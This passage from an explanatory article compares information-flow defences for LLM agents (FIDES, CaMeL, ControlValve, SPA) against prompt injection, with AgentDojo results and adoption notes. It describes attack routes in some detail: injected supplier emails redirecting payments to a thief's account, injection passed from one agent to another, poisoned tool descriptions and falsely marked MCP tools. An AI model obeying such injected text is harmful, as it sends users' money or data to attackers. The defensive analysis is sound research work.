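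and a policy can stop the agent from emailing the summary to either supplier. For integrity, one untrusted source is enough to make the whole result untrusted.

This rule would soon stop an ordinary agent from working, because once the model has read a supplier's email, everything it writes counts as untrusted, including its next tool call. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool or ask a second model, which has no tools, to extract something from it. Before each tool call, a separate program checks the labels. The basic policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call and its arguments are trusted, and it allows data to go only to people who may read it.

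Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the number of successful attacks, after they removed misjudged cases by hand, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Design | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Team chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
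| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped the attacks, and hiding untrusted data helped the agent complete more tasks under those checks. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks with checks, while the ordinary agent completed 42%. Costa and colleagues emphasise this eight-point gain. But the ordinary agent completed 84% without checks, and a drop from 84% to 50% is hard to reconcile with their description of the loss as modest.

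A stronger model reduces the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES beat the ordinary agent under checks by 16 points on average, and its travel score rose from 41% to 68%. GPT-4o had often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably make fewer of these mistakes. It would still not complete tasks that the policies deliberately block, such as banking tasks that require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

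The zero also depends on how the researchers set up the test. They labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack arrived in data labelled as trusted. A company would have to work out for itself which fields outsiders can change. Costa and colleagues also note that their test policies did not check tool arguments, so a payment that the clerk had requested could have passed with the thief's account number in it. The stricter policy, which requires trusted arguments, would stop that payment.

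Sometimes the planning model needs information from a hidden email before it can choose the next step. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list. An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information, so a yes or no carries at most one bit, far too little for a hidden instruction. This works well for checking whether an email proposes a meeting. It works less well for checking whether an invoice matches an order, because a false yes may be enough for a theft to succeed, so ordinary code should make that comparison.

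Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can block direct flows of confidential data, but an outsider may still infer something from which calls the agent makes. For example, if the agent asks Birch for a quotation just after it opens Alder's prices, Birch might guess that Alder was expensive. A rule strict enough to prevent this would stop the agent from doing much after it had read anything confidential.

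### ControlValve, SPA and how the designs compare

ControlValve restricts the order of an agent system's steps. According to jerry940917 (2026) in *Day 8｜其他鄰近研究速讀*, a post in a Taiwanese blogging contest, it uses a control-flow graph, a map of which steps may follow which, prepared before the run begins. For the invoice chain, the map could allow the agents to go from reading an invoice to checking the order and then to paying, but not from reading an invoice to editing a supplier's record. This map would still allow a payment to the wrong account, because the steps would follow a permitted order.

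*SPA* (2026) presents a system for agents that keep data from one request to the next. It plans before reading, as CaMeL does, and controls the flow of information afterwards.

| | CaMeL | FIDES | ControlValve | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended guarantee | Untrusted content can't add a tool call, and values go only where policies allow | Untrusted content doesn't directly choose consequential actions, and private data doesn't flow directly to unauthorised readers | Steps follow a permitted order | Untrusted results can't rewrite the plan, and labels control later flows |
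| Main assumptions | The user's request is trustworthy and the policies are correct | The request, tool descriptions, labels and policies are all sound | The map excludes harmful routes | The labels and policies are correct |
| Added work | A second model, an interpreter and policies | Extra model calls, labels and policies | A map for each system | A planning stage, labels and policies |

CaMeL and FIDES were tested separately on AgentDojo, so the results can't show which is better. The overhead of running these systems is also uncertain. Costa and colleagues say that the extra model calls make FIDES slower and increase the amount of text it processes, but they had not tried to make it efficient.

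*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a general move towards fixed rules outside the model, instead of training the model to refuse. This helps when an attacker adapts, because new wording may fool the model again but doesn't change the rule that a separate program applies to a payment.

Such a rule also needs a test that doesn't depend on the model's own resistance to attack. If a current model ignores nearly all of AgentDojo's standard attacks, zero successful attacks is little evidence that the rules around it work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by inserting the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker already controlled the model, so the enforcement layer has to stop the call by itself.

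### Why the guarantees don't simply add up

Each guarantee holds only under its own assumptions, and connecting two protected agents can break those assumptions. Suppose the clerk's agent and the payment agent both use CaMeL. The clerk's agent extracts the thief's account number, correctly tags it as coming from an email, and writes it into a request to the payment agent. If the tag doesn't travel with the number, the payment agent's planning model treats the whole message as a trusted request from its user, and the thief gets the money even though both copies of CaMeL work as designed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* examines this type of injection, which crosses from one agent to another.

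Permitted flows within one company can also combine to leak data. One policy might let the agent copy order prices into an internal report, and another might let it send the report to suppliers. Each policy could make sense to its writer, but together they would disclose one supplier's prices to another. Dehghantanha lists such combinations among CaMeL's remaining limitations, along with side channels, which leak information indirectly through clues such as timing.

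Using several designs at once doesn't automatically close the gaps. Qu and colleagues argue that existing defences provide only partial coverage, and that this coverage doesn't combine reliably. According to jerry940917, CaMeL and ControlValve both fix their rules before the run, and neither was designed with the other in mind. A ControlValve map could confirm that a payment follows an order check without tracking where the account number came from. Adding CaMeL would help only if the two shared that information and the company had a policy that used it.

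One remedy is to send the labels along with the data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes putting them in an existing MCP metadata field, so that a server can label each result and the agent can label its next call. The receiving program must understand the labels and have a basis for trusting the sender. The labels could then show the payment agent that an account number came from an email, even though a colleague's agent passed the number on.

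*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) models different arrangements of agents, without running any language model, and finds that confining sensitive tools to particular agents can reduce the number of tasks that flow control blocks. This supports keeping the bank login with a separate payment agent, as long as data keeps its labels when it passes between agents.

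### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

If an agent makes its plan before reading untrusted data, the plan can't include steps that appear only in that data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that when untrusted data specifies the actions, the planning model must either see the data, which breaks its isolation, or leave the task unfinished.

Costa and colleagues define the boundary precisely. Let D be the set of possible data and S(d) the set of action sequences that complete the task when the data is d. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works whatever the data turns out to be:

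⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D

An agent can carry out "Send my three latest emails to Ana" without reading the emails, but it has to read the list to carry out "Do everything on my to-do list". In the AgentDojo benchmark, the agent's actions depend on the content of the data in this way in 43.8% of banking tasks, where mistakes can be especially harmful, and 42.9% of team-chat tasks, compared with 10% of travel tasks and 5% of office tasks.

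The planning model can handle some of these tasks by writing branches in advance, such as code that pays if the amounts match and alerts the clerk if they don't. FIDES's yes-or-no answers serve a similar purpose when the agent plans step by step. Neither method helps with an open-ended list, because nobody can write a branch for every item a stranger might put on it.

Another approach lets the agent replan as it works. *SPA* describes an earlier system, f-secure, whose planner adds steps during the run but never sees untrusted results. This keeps hostile text out of the plan, although f-secure doesn't check the source of every argument in a tool call. In a series on extending CaMeL, jerry940917 proposes going further by letting the agent decide what to do as it reads, while reducing its permissions according to what has already happened. As of the eighth post, the project had not yet chosen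 a failed task to test this on.

Reducing the agent's permissions seems the right direction, because an agent that replans after reading a hostile email gives the attacker some influence over the new plan. After reading an email, the invoice agent might be allowed to search for another order or write a question for the clerk, but not to add a payee. A person would still have to handle payments that need a new payee, so replanning would recover only part of the lost work.

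### Who writes the policies

CaMeL and FIDES leave the hardest decisions to whoever writes the rules. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he struggles with such policies and worries about any system that expects ordinary users to write them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* notes that writing CaMeL's policies requires expertise in the subject and that no method derives them automatically. The enforcement layer in *Bounded Agents* needs separate action categories, restrictions and keywords for each of AgentDojo's four settings, and a real company has many more kinds of work.

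For every tool behind Microsoft's experimental gateway for MCP servers, someone has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that passes labels from arguments to results, and write or choose a policy. A company with 40 tools would have to prepare 120 items and revisit them whenever a tool changed.

Microsoft suggests using the hints that many servers already attach to their tools. An agent could freely use a tool marked as read-only and closed to the outside world, and ask a person before using one marked as destructive. This would save a great deal of work with trustworthy servers. But a server's author writes both the hints and the tool descriptions, so a malicious author could mark a harmful tool as read-only.

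Asking the user whenever no policy applies only moves the burden to the clerk, and tests by a researcher named Weng, which jerry940917 summarises, suggest that burden could be heavy. Weng built a display that shows a command's real effects instead of the agent's description of them. It marked nearly 90% of 28,798 ordinary commands as ones it could not show clearly enough for a person to approve, and it gave no warning for about a tenth of 1,330 known ways to misuse system tools. Payments are simpler than computer commands, so a company may do better with a few strict rules about money than with a policy for everything its agents do.

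### Tools that the design assumes are honest

Making the plan before the agent reads emails and web pages protects the plan from their contents, but the planning model still needs descriptions of the available tools. Costa and colleagues assume that these descriptions are trustworthy. If the currency converter's description contains the false instruction about a clearing account, the planning model may put the wrong account into the plan, and FIDES would label that account as trusted.

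*SPA* describes ACE, a system that removes this route by planning with abstract tools, such as one that converts currency. The planning model doesn't receive the names, descriptions or parameters of the tools the company has installed, so a poisoned description can't influence the plan. However, the system still has to match each abstract tool to a real one.

A tool can still run malicious code when its description is hidden, and none of these designs would have stopped postmark-mcp from adding its hidden recipient. A company that uses CaMeL still has to check its components and confine each tool to the files and network addresses it needs.

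### Adoption in agent products

McKerchar wrote in 2026 that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern, citing Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI among the examples. The article predates a release by Microsoft on 20 May, so this claim was already becoming out of date when it reached a wider audience.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an optional, experimental feature in Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. The feature includes a version of the Dual LLM pattern, in which a second model without tools reads untrusted content. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent has since gained experimental label checks, which are also optional. GitHub's MCP server can supply the labels, but the checks don't yet cover all of that server's tools or any other MCP servers.

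At least one widely used agent now offers information-flow control, although not as standard protection. The labels are also coarse. GitHub's server marks everything in a private repository as trusted, even though the repository can contain a README or an AGENTS.md file from outside.

In Agent Framework, labels last for the rest of the run, so a single untrusted message can restrict everything the agent does afterwards unless the developer removes it from the context or hides it in a variable. Too little restriction is easier to miss. The framework treats any tool without a label as trusted and public, so if a developer connects an invoice parser and forgets to label it, the agent will treat the account numbers on every invoice as trusted. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default.
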